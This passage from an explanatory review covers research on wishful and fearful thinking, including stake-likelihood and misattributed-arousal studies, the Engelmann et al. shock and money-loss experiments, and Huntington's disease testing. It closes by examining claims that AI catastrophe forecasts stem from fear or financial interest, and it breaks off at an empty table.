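If the $211 simply reflected that a worse death is worth paying more to avoid, the gruesome description should also have raised the payment for the higher risk, but it barely did. Each group had only 13 to 20 students, so the result is tentative, and Zeckhauser and Sunstein present it that way.

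They also cite a 1994 finding by Alhakami and Slovic that discussing an unlikely danger makes people more concerned about it, even when most of the discussion is trustworthy assurance that the danger is tiny. Greater concern might come from a higher estimate, a clearer picture of the disaster, or both, and researchers could distinguish these only by asking people about the probability. Choices are ambiguous in the same way. In Lerner and Keltner's disease problem, the researchers stated the odds, so a fearful student who chose the safe program may have disliked gambling with lives. Lu and colleagues found no relationship between fear and choices in this problem. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Bartholomeyczik and colleagues that also found no evidence that fear from an unrelated source changes risky choices.

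### Mistaking excitement for likelihood

The sad stories and news clips changed how people felt. But an outcome that matters to people can itself produce feelings, and they might take those feelings as information about whether it will happen.

A fan's heart may race during a cup final because she cares about the result. If someone asks her how likely her team is to win, she may picture the win and notice how excited she is. People also get excited when they think something is about to happen, so her racing heart could mean either that the win matters to her or that it is likely. If she takes some of her excitement as a sign that the win is likely, she has misattributed her arousal, and her estimate goes up.

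Now suppose she had been asked how likely her team was to *lose*. She pictures the defeat, and her heart races just as fast. If she misreads her arousal in the same way, her estimate of a defeat goes up too. This is the stake-likelihood effect, the claim that having something at stake in an event makes it seem more likely, whether the event is good or bad.

The table uses invented numbers to show how this differs from wishful and fearful thinking. In this example, the teams are evenly matched and each bias changes an estimate by 8 points.

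| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Wishful thinking | 58% | 42% | 100% |
| Fearful thinking | 42% | 58% | 100% |
| Misattributed arousal | 58% | 58% | 116% |

Misattributed arousal makes the same fan seem hopeful when asked about a win and gloomy when asked about a defeat. Her error depends on which outcome she is considering, not on whether she is an optimist. To detect this, researchers have to ask different fans about each outcome, because a fan who has just given her team a 58% chance of winning will probably say 42% for a defeat to be consistent. They also need a comparison group with no stake in the result, because anyone who concentrates on one outcome may think of more reasons for it than against it. This could make the average estimates for a win and a defeat add up to more than 100% even without arousal.

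The theory also changes how to read the earlier experiments with money. In Krizan and Windschitl's pooled games of chance, the difference between good and bad outcomes was near zero, which could mean that a stake had no effect or that it raised both estimates equally. Comparing good and bad outcomes with ones that carry no payoff is more informative. In Windschitl and colleagues' trivia experiment, estimates were about 2 points higher for answers that would gain or lose participants a dollar than for answers with no payoff. The theory predicts this pattern, but the difference is so small that chance could easily have produced it.

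### Vosgerau's four studies

In *How prevalent is wishful thinking* (2010), Joachim Vosgerau proposed that the arousal people feel when they have a stake in an event makes them judge it more likely, and he tested this in four studies. The first found that arousal increased people's judgments of how likely events were. The theory requires that arousal can change such judgments, but the finding doesn't show whether arousal from having a stake has the same effect.

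Vosgerau concluded that people judged events more likely when they had a stake in them because they misattributed the arousal the stake produced. Psychologists usually test for misattribution by giving some participants another explanation for how they feel. A student who blames coffee for her nerves has less reason to take them as a sign of bad news. Shepperd, Grace and colleagues did this in their experiment with the envelopes, and the lower forecasts reported earlier came from students who were given no other explanation. Some of those students may therefore have lowered their forecasts because they took their nervousness as a sign of a bad score, not because they were trying to prepare for one.

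In the third study, Vosgerau found the misattribution for both desirable and undesirable events. This result distinguishes the theory from wishful thinking, which can't explain why an unwanted event seems more likely than a neutral one, and from fearful thinking, which can't explain why a wanted event does.

The last study tested the theory on soccer fans, who have a real stake in a result they can't control. Vosgerau found both optimism and pessimism in their likelihood judgments. Studying fans is more realistic than studying people in a laboratory, but researchers can't assign people to be fans. Fans also know more about their team than other people do, so their estimates may differ for reasons unrelated to arousal.

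Vosgerau concluded that wishful thinking might be less common than psychologists believed and that pessimism might be as common as optimism. If so, much of the evidence for optimism could reflect researchers' choice of questions, since people asked only about success will look optimistic.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

de Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, tried to reproduce the effect in two ways. In a direct replication, researchers follow the original procedure as closely as they can. In a conceptual replication, they test the same idea with a different procedure. The two protect against different mistakes. If only a conceptual replication fails, the new procedure may be at fault, and if only a direct one succeeds, the effect may depend on some peculiarity of the original experiment. Here both kinds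 failed.

One failure to find an effect can easily be due to chance, particularly if the effect is small. De Molière and Harris therefore combined their results in a Bayesian meta-analysis, which compares how probable the data would be with and without an effect. The data were more probable without one, which is stronger evidence against an effect than the lack of a significant difference. The result still depends on how large the researchers assume the effect would be if it existed. Data that are strong evidence against a difference of 10 percentage points may be only weak evidence for or against a difference of one.

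Harris, who also ran the orchard experiments, favors a rival explanation for severity effects, asymmetric loss. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but a replication by researchers with no theory to defend would be valuable.

The failures concern one use of misattribution, and people may still misread their arousal in other situations. In *Conditions under which Arousal Does and Does Not Elevate Height Estimates*, participants looked at arousing pictures before estimating the height of a balcony. They overestimated the height while still aroused, but not after a delay that gave the arousal time to fade. The pictures had nothing to do with the balcony, so participants seem to have used their arousal as a cue to how dangerous the drop was.

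Other effects of arousal have been hard to replicate. In a 2011 experiment by Berger with 40 students, those who were more physically aroused were more likely to email a news article to someone. *Does physiological arousal increase social transmission of information* reports two replications, with 111 and 160 participants, that used the same arousal method and found no such effect. *Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* reports a failure to replicate the finding that brain responses to mistakes change when people can attribute their anxiety to something else. Neither study measured probability estimates, but both suggest caution about small, surprising effects of misattributed arousal.

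There is little support left for the claim that having a stake in an event generally makes it seem more likely. Arousal might still matter where it is much stronger than in these experiments. Vosgerau's point about the wording of questions doesn't depend on arousal. If a forecaster's estimates of success and failure add up to more than 100% for any reason, she will seem hopeful or fearful depending on which one she is asked for.

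### Bodily signals and a sense of power

Even if having something at stake doesn't usually raise estimates, arousal might explain the narrower finding that people judged poisonous apples more likely than sour ones. Reading about a child's death is upsetting, and volunteers might have taken their distress as a sign of danger. De Molière tested this in a doctoral thesis at University College London, *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates* (2015).

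One way to test whether bodily arousal raises estimates is to see whether the effect depends on interoception, the ability to sense what is happening in one's own body. Someone who hardly notices her heartbeat can't easily mistake it for a sign of anything. In two experiments, the effect of a bad outcome on people's estimates depended on how sensitive they said they were to bodily signals, but not on their sensitivity when de Molière measured it objectively. She also measured arousal directly, from changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, and again found no evidence that arousal caused the effect.

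The results for interoception are less decisive than those for skin conductance, because sensitivity to bodily signals could either strengthen or weaken the effect of arousal on estimates. A person who notices her heartbeat has more to misread, but she may also be better at recognizing what caused it. Measuring arousal directly, through skin conductance, avoids this problem. If upsetting stories raise estimates by arousing people, changes in arousal should be correlated with changes in the estimates.

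De Molière then used people's sense of power over others to compare the misattribution and asymmetric-loss explanations. Earlier research had suggested that people who feel powerful are more aware of their bodies and feel more in control of events. Misattribution therefore predicts a larger severity effect in powerful people, because they have more bodily signals to misread. Asymmetric loss predicts the same effect because powerful people feel able to prevent the harm, so underestimating its likelihood would be a serious mistake.

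Across four studies, powerful people, but not powerless people, gave higher probabilities to negative events. De Molière also varied whether anyone could control the event, and the results supported the asymmetric loss explanation. These results agree with the orchard experiments, in which estimates were higher when the farmer still had a decision to make.

A feeling of control might also affect estimates, whether or not they involve losses. *Subjective probability is modulated by emotions* describes experiments on emotional dominance, roughly how much someone feels in control of a situation. People who felt more dominant avoided extreme numbers, giving more similar estimates for likely and unlikely combinations of events. A second study used a writing task to make some participants feel dominant, and the results suggested that the feeling caused the difference. Moving estimates towards the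 middle raises them for rare events, including many disasters. But it should raise the estimate for a harmless rare event just as much, so it can't explain why a severe outcome seems more likely than a mild one on the same evidence.

Like the orchard experiments, the findings about power don't fit well with the idea that fear causes the severity effect, since powerless people should be more frightened. De Molière didn't test fear itself, and frightened people might respond differently when the danger is their own. However, in the electric-shock experiments in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann et al., 2024), a personal threat made people more hopeful.

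## Experiments in which threat makes people more hopeful

In experiments with 1,714 participants, Engelmann et al. found that people were worse at recognizing a pattern when it meant that they might get an electric shock or lose money. If dread made a danger seem more likely, people should have been quick to notice these signs that something was about to hurt them.

### Shocks and lost money

The first experiment took place in a laboratory in Amsterdam with 60 participants. Each participant set the strength of the shocks by rating test shocks until they reached 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch then appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and the participant had to say whether it tilted left or right.

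Participants knew in advance which tilt was threatening. A shock followed patches with that tilt a third of the time, within eight seconds, and never followed patches with the other tilt. Participants' answers had no effect on the shocks, but accurate answers could earn them money. The threatening tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so someone without a bias should have recognized threatening and safe patches equally well.

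Participants identified 72.3% of the safe patches and 68.6% of the threatening ones. Three online experiments then replaced the shock with a loss of money. Participants could lose a fifth of their starting sum whenever the threatening pattern appeared. Some again judged a single patch, some judged which way a series of eight patches mostly leaned, and others judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue.

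| Task | Participants | Threat | Estimated gap in accuracy (safe minus threatening) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 60 | Shock | 4.1 points |
| One patch | 221 | Losing £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 points |
| Eight patches | 426 | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 100 dots | 407 | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

All four gaps were statistically significant. Across all participants, accuracy averaged 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones, a gap of 8.3 points. This gap is about twice as large as the change in people's answers, because a preference for the safe answer both raises accuracy on safe patterns and lowers it on threatening ones. With equal numbers of safe and threatening patterns, people gave the threatening answer about 46% of the time instead of 50%. This shift is roughly as large as the effect of the poisonous apples, but in the opposite direction.

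In the shock experiment, participants also stated their confidence in each answer, from 50% to 100%, under a payment rule that rewarded honesty. On average, they gave the threatening tilt a probability of 48.6%, when the true figure was 50%. Since only a third of threatening patches led to a shock, this lowers the implied chance of a shock from 16.7% to 16.2%. People who had only guessed, and honestly reported their confidence, would have said 50%, which favors neither tilt. So participants seem to have believed some of their comforting answers, although they may also have wanted to sound consistent with the answer they had just given.

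To check whether fear had simply disrupted people's performance, Engelmann et al. included trials without any threat in two of the money experiments. Accuracy on these trials fell between accuracy on the safe and threatening patterns, as it should if threat pushes people towards the safe answer. The gap also doesn't seem to depend on participants thinking they could prevent a loss by giving the safe answer. It was 8.3 points among the 81% who later said correctly what had caused the losses, not significantly different from the 9.7 points among the others.

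In a 2019 version of the paper, Engelmann et al. report that about 63% of participants in the shock experiment were hopeful, meaning more accurate on safe patches, while the rest showed no bias or were pessimistic. The later experiments suggest that these differences between people are partly stable, since a person's bias in half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their bias in the other half. Among people who found the instructions easy, those who described themselves as expecting the worst were less hopeful in the task.

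### Unclear patterns and bonuses for accuracy

The bias was larger in all four experiments when the pattern was harder to identify. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patches and 8 points for the hardest. This resembles the results of the earlier trivia experiments, in which people chose the answer they wanted mainly when they had no good reason to choose another.

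Paying people more for accuracy usually didn't help. With a single patch and a possible loss of money, the gap was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 when it could earn £8. Participants took longer to answer for the larger bonus and said they concentrated harder, but the patch had already disappeared, so they couldn't look at it again.

The dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, so people could count them. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant bias, while the 53% who never counted were right 73% of the time. Among those who sometimes counted, a larger bonus reduced the bias. The larger bonus seems to have helped only when it led people to collect better evidence.

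The bias could cost participants money. When £8 was at stake, they correctly identified 60.3% of the patterns that threatened a loss, compared with 71.2% of patterns in trials without a threat. This 10.9-percentage-point difference reduced their expected bonus by about £0.87, or roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they had signed up.

### Trading accuracy for comfort

The proposed explanation is that a comforting belief makes the wait less unpleasant. Engelmann et al. describe this with a model in which a person weighs her comfort against the cost of being wrong. Suppose she honestly thinks there is a probability *p* that the threatening pattern appeared. In simplified notation, the belief *b* that she adopts is

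b = p − A / (M + 2k)

Here *A* is how much she dreads the shock, which depends on how anxious she is, how painful the shock would be and how often a threatening pattern leads to one. *M* is the bonus for accuracy, and *k* is how hard it is for her to fool herself, which increases when the evidence is clearer.

In an example with invented numbers, *p* is 50%, *A* is 0.3, *M* is 1 and *k* is 2.5. She then lowers her belief by 0.3/6, or 5 percentage points, to 45%. If the bonus rises to 20, she should lower it by only 1.2 points, because mistakes now cost her more. If instead the shock becomes twice as bad, she should lower it by 10 points.

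The experiments support the prediction about clear evidence but not the other two. Bonuses up to 200 times as large didn't reduce the bias unless people could gather more evidence. Increasing the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 raised average anxiety from 3.39 to 4.15 on a five-point scale, but widened the accuracy gap by only about 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Engelmann et al. therefore propose a second model, in which people can fool themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it, and don't have to weigh the comfort of a belief against its drawbacks.

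The weak effect of larger losses also raises a question about the role of anxiety. People who reported more anxiety tended to be more biased, but the relationship was clearly significant only after the researchers excluded people who had found the instructions difficult. The researchers also did not randomly assign participants' anxiety levels, so this relationship does not show that anxiety caused the bias.

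### Losses and missed gains

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. Half of the participants started with £16 and lost £0.50 each time one kind of patch appeared. The others started with nothing and gained £0.50 each time one kind appeared. Both groups could expect to have £8 after 32 trials, but those facing losses reported more anxiety.

People facing losses were about 14 points more accurate on patches that cost them nothing. People facing gains were slightly pessimistic: they were about 5 points more accurate on patches that didn't earn them money. Engelmann et al. conclude that negative emotions are an important cause of wishful thinking, and suggest this is why earlier experiments, which mostly used gains, found little of it.

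One proposed explanation for the pessimism about gains is that it may be a form of insurance. Someone who reports no gain earns the accuracy bonus if she is right, which partly makes up for missing the gain. In support of this, the pessimism was small and not statistically significant among people who said they liked taking risks. Insurance can't explain the hopefulness about losses, because someone insuring herself against a loss would report the losing pattern more often, not less.

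Part of the result may have another explanation. People in both groups were too reluctant to report the patch with money attached, perhaps because they want more evidence before saying that something will happen than before saying that nothing will. If this reluctance were equally strong in both groups, and hope affected gains and losses equally but in opposite directions, reluctance would account for 9.5 of the 14 points and hope for 4.5. Reluctance would also explain why the size of the loss made so little difference.

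Among people who reported the strongest emotions, the bias against reporting gains became small and statistically insignificant, while the bias against reporting losses remained strong. We would expect this result if emotion makes people hopeful. Researchers could separate hope from reluctance by marking one pattern in the same way without attaching a payment to it.

### Huntington's disease

In the laboratory people wait a few seconds for a brief shock, but some people live for decades with the possibility of a fatal disease. Huntington's disease, which damages the nervous system, usually appears in middle age, has no cure and kills about 20 years after it begins. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show for certain whether they inherited it, and the laboratory work costs $200 to $300.

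*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) studied 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and hadn't taken the genetic test for it when they joined. About 7% took the test over about ten years. At each visit, participants stated the probability that they carried the gene, and an examiner looked for signs of the disease.

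As signs of the disease appeared, untested people's actual probability of carrying the gene rose from 50% to nearly 100%, but their average estimate rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Even when the examiner was more than 99% confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% of these people said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

Untested people also behaved as if they were healthy. They retired, divorced and changed their finances at about the same rates as people who knew they didn't have the gene, whereas people who knew they had it were more than twice as likely to retire as those who knew they didn't. Even untested people whose signs implied a risk above 90% largely behaved as if they were healthy, though there was some evidence that they retired more often.

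Oster and colleagues explain this with a model like the one for the shocks. A test helps people plan, but it can stop them from believing they are healthy. Suppose a healthy life is worth 1, a life with the disease is worth 0, and making the wrong plans subtracts 0.5. For someone with a 50% risk, the test is worth 0.25 because it prevents bad plans. If looking forward to her future matters to her 0.2 times as much as living it, she loses 0.10 by giving up the comforting belief, so the test is still worth 0.15. If it matters 0.5 times as much or more, she should never take the test, even for free.

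The model also explains why people with more signs were more likely to take the test, since acting healthy becomes more harmful as the risk rises. But in its simplest form it implies that people would be certain they are healthy until the risk becomes high, and very few people were that certain.

The low estimates have other possible explanations. The examiners didn't tell participants what they had found, and people can easily miss early signs. The disease also affects thinking, although Oster and colleagues found that people with mild signs were slow to raise their estimates too. People who recognized their symptoms could also take the test and leave the untested group, as 75% of untested people who noticed symptoms did in another dataset. Those who remained would then look optimistic even if nobody had deceived themselves. Their departure probably doesn't explain all of the optimism, because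 testing was uncommon even among people with the clearest signs.

### Covid-19

The evidence about Covid-19 is less direct. Engelmann et al. cite 2021 work by Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, and by Islam, as evidence that people more exposed to the virus became less worried about the chance of infection. These people also seem to have been seeking comfort.

But Islam found that people deciding whether to go to a coffee shop during the pandemic distorted the risk to others rather than the risk to themselves. Engelmann et al. therefore think these people had a social motive rather than anxiety about their own health. Someone who wants to go out may play down the danger to other customers so that she doesn't feel selfish, even if she isn't afraid of the virus.

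### Taking in bad news under threat

Threat can also make people respond more to bad news. In *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (2018), Garrett, González-Garzón and colleagues told 19 people that they would have to give a speech on a surprise topic to a panel of judges, and gave them difficult mathematics problems. Another 16 people expected to write an essay that nobody would judge, and did easy problems. The first group became more anxious, and their skin conductance showed more arousal.

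Everyone then estimated their own chance of experiencing each of 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw how common the event was among similar people, and later they estimated their own risk again. The researchers counted a statistic as good news if it was lower than the person's first estimate and as bad news if it was higher.

Garrett and colleagues measured how well people used the statistics by correlating the gap between each first estimate and the statistic with how far the person then moved towards it. In the calm group this correlation was higher for good news than for bad. In the threatened group there was no significant difference, because these people responded more to bad news than the calm group did. People whose anxiety and arousal had risen most responded most to bad news. The researchers found a similar relationship with anxiety in 28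 Colorado firefighters who did the task online while on duty.

*Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* doesn't show that frightened people overestimate danger, because before seeing the statistics the threatened group gave an average estimate of 30% and the calm group 31%. The threat seems to have changed only how people used new information. The laboratory groups were small, and the second study can't establish the cause because nobody manipulated the anxiety of its 28 firefighters. *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating* also reports that people's preference for good news weakens when their circumstances change greatly.

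### Whether updating tasks measure bias

Critics doubt that responding more to good news in this task is a bias. Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that people who follow the rules of probability could produce the same pattern.

A careful driver has half the average odds of a certain kind of accident. She believes 40% of people have one. The average odds are then 2 to 3, so hers are 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. A researcher now tells her that the true average is 30%. This is lower than she thought, so she correctly reduces her own estimate to about 18%. But 30% is higher than her original 25%, so it is classed as bad news in the task, and her estimate seems to have moved the wrong way.

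Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking people what they think the *average* risk is and comparing that with the statistic. Garrett and colleagues say that earlier studies found the same bias when they did this. But even then, good news should sometimes change people's estimates of their own risk more than bad news does, when both correct an error of the same size. If the driver thought the average was 40% and learns that it is 30%, she should lower her own estimate by about 7.4 points. If she had thought it was 20%, she should raise her estimate by only 6.5 points, from 11.1% to 17.6%. For someone with above-average risk, the bad news should have the larger effect, but many people believe their risk is below average.

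In 2022, Burton, Harris and colleagues reported that the asymmetry also appears with neutral life events, for which nobody has a reason to prefer high or low numbers. This suggests that the task can produce the asymmetry without optimism.

This dispute is less of a problem for the comparison between threatened and calm people, because they were randomly assigned to their groups and did the same task. But it affects how to interpret the result. If calm people were ignoring bad news, threat improved people's reasoning. If calm people were updating correctly, the threatened group may have given bad news too much weight, which would be closer to fearful thinking.

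Asking about shared risks avoids part of the problem. *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (2025) describes a study in which people estimated how likely 20 harmful consequences of climate change were, saw the scientific forecast for each and estimated again. Both numbers were about the same event, so people had no private information about their own risk to combine with the forecast. The paper reports that people who updated more optimistically went on to behave in less environmentally friendly ways. Some of them may have trusted alarming forecasts less, which isn't necessarily wishful thinking.

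### Why threat has opposite effects

The pessimistic and hopeful results come from situations that differ in several ways at once.

| Situation | Direction | Wait | Could anyone act on the estimate? | What people judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an exam back | Pessimistic | Minutes | No | Their own mark |
| Billing error | Pessimistic if short of money | Three weeks | No | A percentage, after reading that the rate was 25% |
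| Poisonous apples | Pessimistic | None (fictional) | Yes | A percentage, from a visible grid |
| Shocks and losses | Hopeful | Up to 8 seconds | No | Which pattern they had seen |
| Huntington's disease | Hopeful | Years | They could plan but not prevent it | A percentage, from family history and symptoms |

The length of the wait doesn't explain the pattern by itself. People were hopeful a few seconds before a shock and years before an illness, but pessimistic minutes before getting an exam back. If people always braced for the worst at the last moment, the shocks should have produced the most pessimism. Perhaps people brace only when their hope has had time to grow, and they have little hope to lose on the 150th of 216 trials. This is conjecture, as Engelmann et al. didn't compare short waits with long ones. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy study the effect of delay in *Motivated Beliefs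 Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, a 2025 working paper.

The chance to act is a more promising explanation. Asymmetric loss gives people a reason to estimate high when they can still prevent a danger, as in the orchard experiments. If they can't prevent it, a low estimate does little harm and makes the wait easier, which fits the shock experiments. Engelmann et al. propose testing whether people would become less hopeful if they could pay to avert the danger. But the chance to act can explain only some of the differences, because students waiting for exam results were pessimistic even though they couldn't do anything either.

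Researchers have tested the role of ambiguity more thoroughly, and all four pattern tasks produced the same result. But ambiguity seems to affect how large a bias can become, not its direction. Unclear evidence can also increase pessimism, as in the example of the engineer and the dam.

The form of the question matters too. Most of the evidence for hopefulness comes from experiments in which people chose between two answers. In the experiments with cards and basketball, such choices also produced more wishful thinking than probability judgments did. The form of the question can't be the whole explanation, since stated probabilities moved in the same direction in the shock experiment. But the experiments with monetary losses, including the one with the 16.5-point gap, didn't measure probabilities. A bias in recognizing patterns may also be a poor guide to how a person views distant dangers.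 In a 2022 version of the paper, Engelmann et al. report that the bias didn't correlate with worry about climate change.

The experiments also differed in what people feared. Participants in the shock experiment feared the event they were judging, so they could calm themselves by believing it wouldn't happen. Garrett and colleagues chose a threat unrelated to the events in their task. Someone dreading a speech gets no relief from believing she won't be burgled. Fear from another source might therefore make people more cautious, while fear of the event itself might make them look for comfort. This would also help explain why generally fearful people were pessimistic about their futures in the survey by Lu and colleagues, while people anxious about losing money tended to be more hopeful in the pattern tasks.

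The experiment with the invented medical condition is a problem for this explanation, because those students were also judging the outcome they dreaded, and they gave it a higher probability when they expected to be tested. An experiment could settle the matter by threatening some people with the outcome they have to judge and others with something unrelated, then asking both groups for a probability.

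## The charge that AI catastrophe forecasts come from wish or fear

An AI catastrophe forecast is a stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Researchers and executives have warned of such a disaster for years, and critics have often attributed the warnings to the warners' feelings or interests. The dispute grew much louder in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) writes that Coxon accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

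Some critics think people who warn of AI catastrophe are frightened, and others think they profit from frightening people. A frightened person believes her own forecast, so if fear has raised it, her belief is wrong. Someone who exaggerates for money may privately believe a much lower number, in which case only the reported forecast is wrong.

### Fear projected onto the world

One detailed version of the accusation about fear appears in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI. The writer, a member since 2011, thinks the danger is real but suspects that the desperate way people talk about it has another cause.

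The writer's parents have heard warnings about the end of the world since they were young, from unbreathable air in the 1970s to the Mayan calendar in 2012. The father thinks these warnings arise because people who can't face their own deaths feel instead that the world is in danger, and so treat plausible problems as threats to everyone's existence.

The writer suggests an earlier source, pain from before a child could speak. An infant who needs comfort can only cry for it. As an adult, the same person may still feel the distress but experience it as a fact about the world, and describe the world as horrifying. When other people agree, she feels heard but not comforted, so she describes it in stronger terms. A group of such people would grow increasingly certain of doom, whatever was happening in AI.

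*Consider chilling out in 2028* offers no evidence that worried people had painful infancies, and its writer is unsure whether any of this is happening. The parents' list of failed warnings doesn't add much. It includes climate change, which is a real danger, so their habit of dismissing each new warning has already misled them once. Any list of past warnings about human extinction would also contain only false ones, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

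As a test, the writer proposes that if January 2028 feels much like 2025, people on LessWrong should pause and reconsider their focus on doom. The first person to reply objects that most people who expect powerful AI fairly soon think it is most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, and that few of them expect anything terrible by 2028. We would therefore probably see an uneventful 2028 whether their forecasts came from fear or from good reasoning. The writer also recognizes that if a predicted disaster doesn't happen, believers can say the warning helped prevent it.

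A better test would follow forecasters whose mood improves for a reason unrelated to AI, such as taking up exercise. If they then predict a lower chance of catastrophe without having learned anything new about AI, their earlier mood was probably raising their forecasts. Finding that worried people feel bad would show little, because anyone who becomes convinced that a catastrophe is coming will probably feel worse.

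More arguments for the danger can't settle the matter, because frightened people might find bad arguments convincing. Showing that someone is frightened doesn't settle it either, because fear can be a response to real danger, as it is in a burning building.

### General foreboding

Another version of the charge is that AI experts share the public's pessimism and then use their intelligence to argue for it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means looking for reasons to support a conclusion one already wants to reach. The psychologist Tali Sharot has written that people are usually optimistic about their own lives but pessimistic about their country's future. People also tend to prefer what they already have and to avoid uncertainty, which makes them wary of new technology.

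Wariness of new technology may well explain some of the public's unease about AI, but it is a poor explanation for the fears of people who have spent their careers building it. Motivated reasoning can support optimism as easily as pessimism, so a critic needs a separate reason to think that the experts wanted the gloomy conclusion. Sharot's contrast between optimism about one's own life and pessimism about society doesn't provide one. An AI catastrophe would happen to the forecaster as well as to society, so the forecaster's optimism about her own life should make her doubt it.

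### Money, attention and importance

Other critics say that the warners benefit from their warnings. AI researcher Andrew Ng lists several ways this could work in a letter to readers, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*:

- A company that trains large models can push governments to regulate its competitors, including those who give their models away.
- An entrepreneur can attract investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot of money.
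- Frightening claims are a cheap way to get attention.
- A company or a legislator can promise to protect people from the danger.
- A business that helps others comply with AI laws gains customers when there are more laws.

Ng also describes how a person could become more alarmist without planning to. Someone makes a mild statement about the dangers of AI, receives attention and praise for it, and makes a stronger one next time. After a few rounds, she feels obliged to stay consistent with what she has said. This differs from a sales tactic because she may believe every word, although the result may sound the same.

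In government, David Sacks has made the accusation most persistently. He was the White House's AI czar until May 2026 and still advises President Trump. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in May 2025 that Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the most sensational version of concerns that could be legitimate. That October he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In regulatory capture, established companies shape the rules for their own benefit, for instance by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. In September 2026 he extended the accusation to politicians. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that the fear was "becoming a panic" and that an election gave political actors a reason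 to amplify it.

Jensen Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that he called the intentions of chief executives who ask for regulation "deeply conflicted". *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huang put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at 0%. He said the warnings made no sense to him coming from these people, so they must have ulterior reasons, though he didn't know what those were. Huang infers a hidden motive from his belief that the warnings are unfounded, so using that motive as evidence that they are unfounded would be circular.

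Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that he calls Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei means what he says. In the same interview, as summarized by De Agostini (2026) in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, LeCun says that some people who work on AI safety are overly alarmed about the risks, and he worries that their alarm will lead to regulatory capture. These views are compatible, since a company can profit from a fear that its leaders sincerely feel.

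LeCun also calls the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Michael Serazio, who studies media and culture at Boston College, argues nearly the opposite in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He says the most valuable companies in history need to appear to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than something that could kill everyone. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, but accepts that the risks may be real.

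Believing in a danger can also flatter the believer. In Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, says that disaster scenarios help the leading AI companies recruit certain kinds of people. Ball argues that the industry cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and has come to believe it. If so, the people who warn of disaster would be engaged in a kind of wishful thinking, even though none of them wants to die. Wanting their work to be important would lead them to overestimate how powerful AI will become, which would make both the hoped-for benefits and the feared disasters seem more likely.

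### People who gain nothing from the warnings

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the accusation about profit clearly false and points out that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. In a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without a company affiliation, over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left his job at Google to do it.

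Alexander also shows that some company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, Amodei was discussing the possibility that a superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and he didn't work in the technology industry, so that concern can't have come from a wish to sell Anthropic's products.

Some people who warn of AI catastrophe have risked a lot of money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars.

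These facts make it hard to explain the warnings in general as a plan to make money for AI companies, but they are less useful against the other accusations. A frightened person might also give up $2 million, so Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he was sincere but not that he was right. Amodei's early concern is compatible with Ng's account, in which people feel bound by what they said years ago. Academics don't own shares in Anthropic, but they can enjoy attention and praise. People who already fear AI may also be more likely to take jobs making it safe, in which case widespread alarm among safety researchers partly reflects who applied.

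Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* distinguishes AI companies' interests from those of their employees. If the warnings are marketing, they have failed badly, because they have led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when Anthropic and OpenAI need to grow quickly and prepare to sell shares to the public. But an employee who resigns and speaks out can expect podcast appearances, a book deal or a job with a campaign group. Big Technology adds that this doesn't invalidate what the employee says.

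The table sets out what each explanation implies about sincerity, and what evidence would count against it.

| Explanation for the warnings | Do the warners believe them? | Evidence against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
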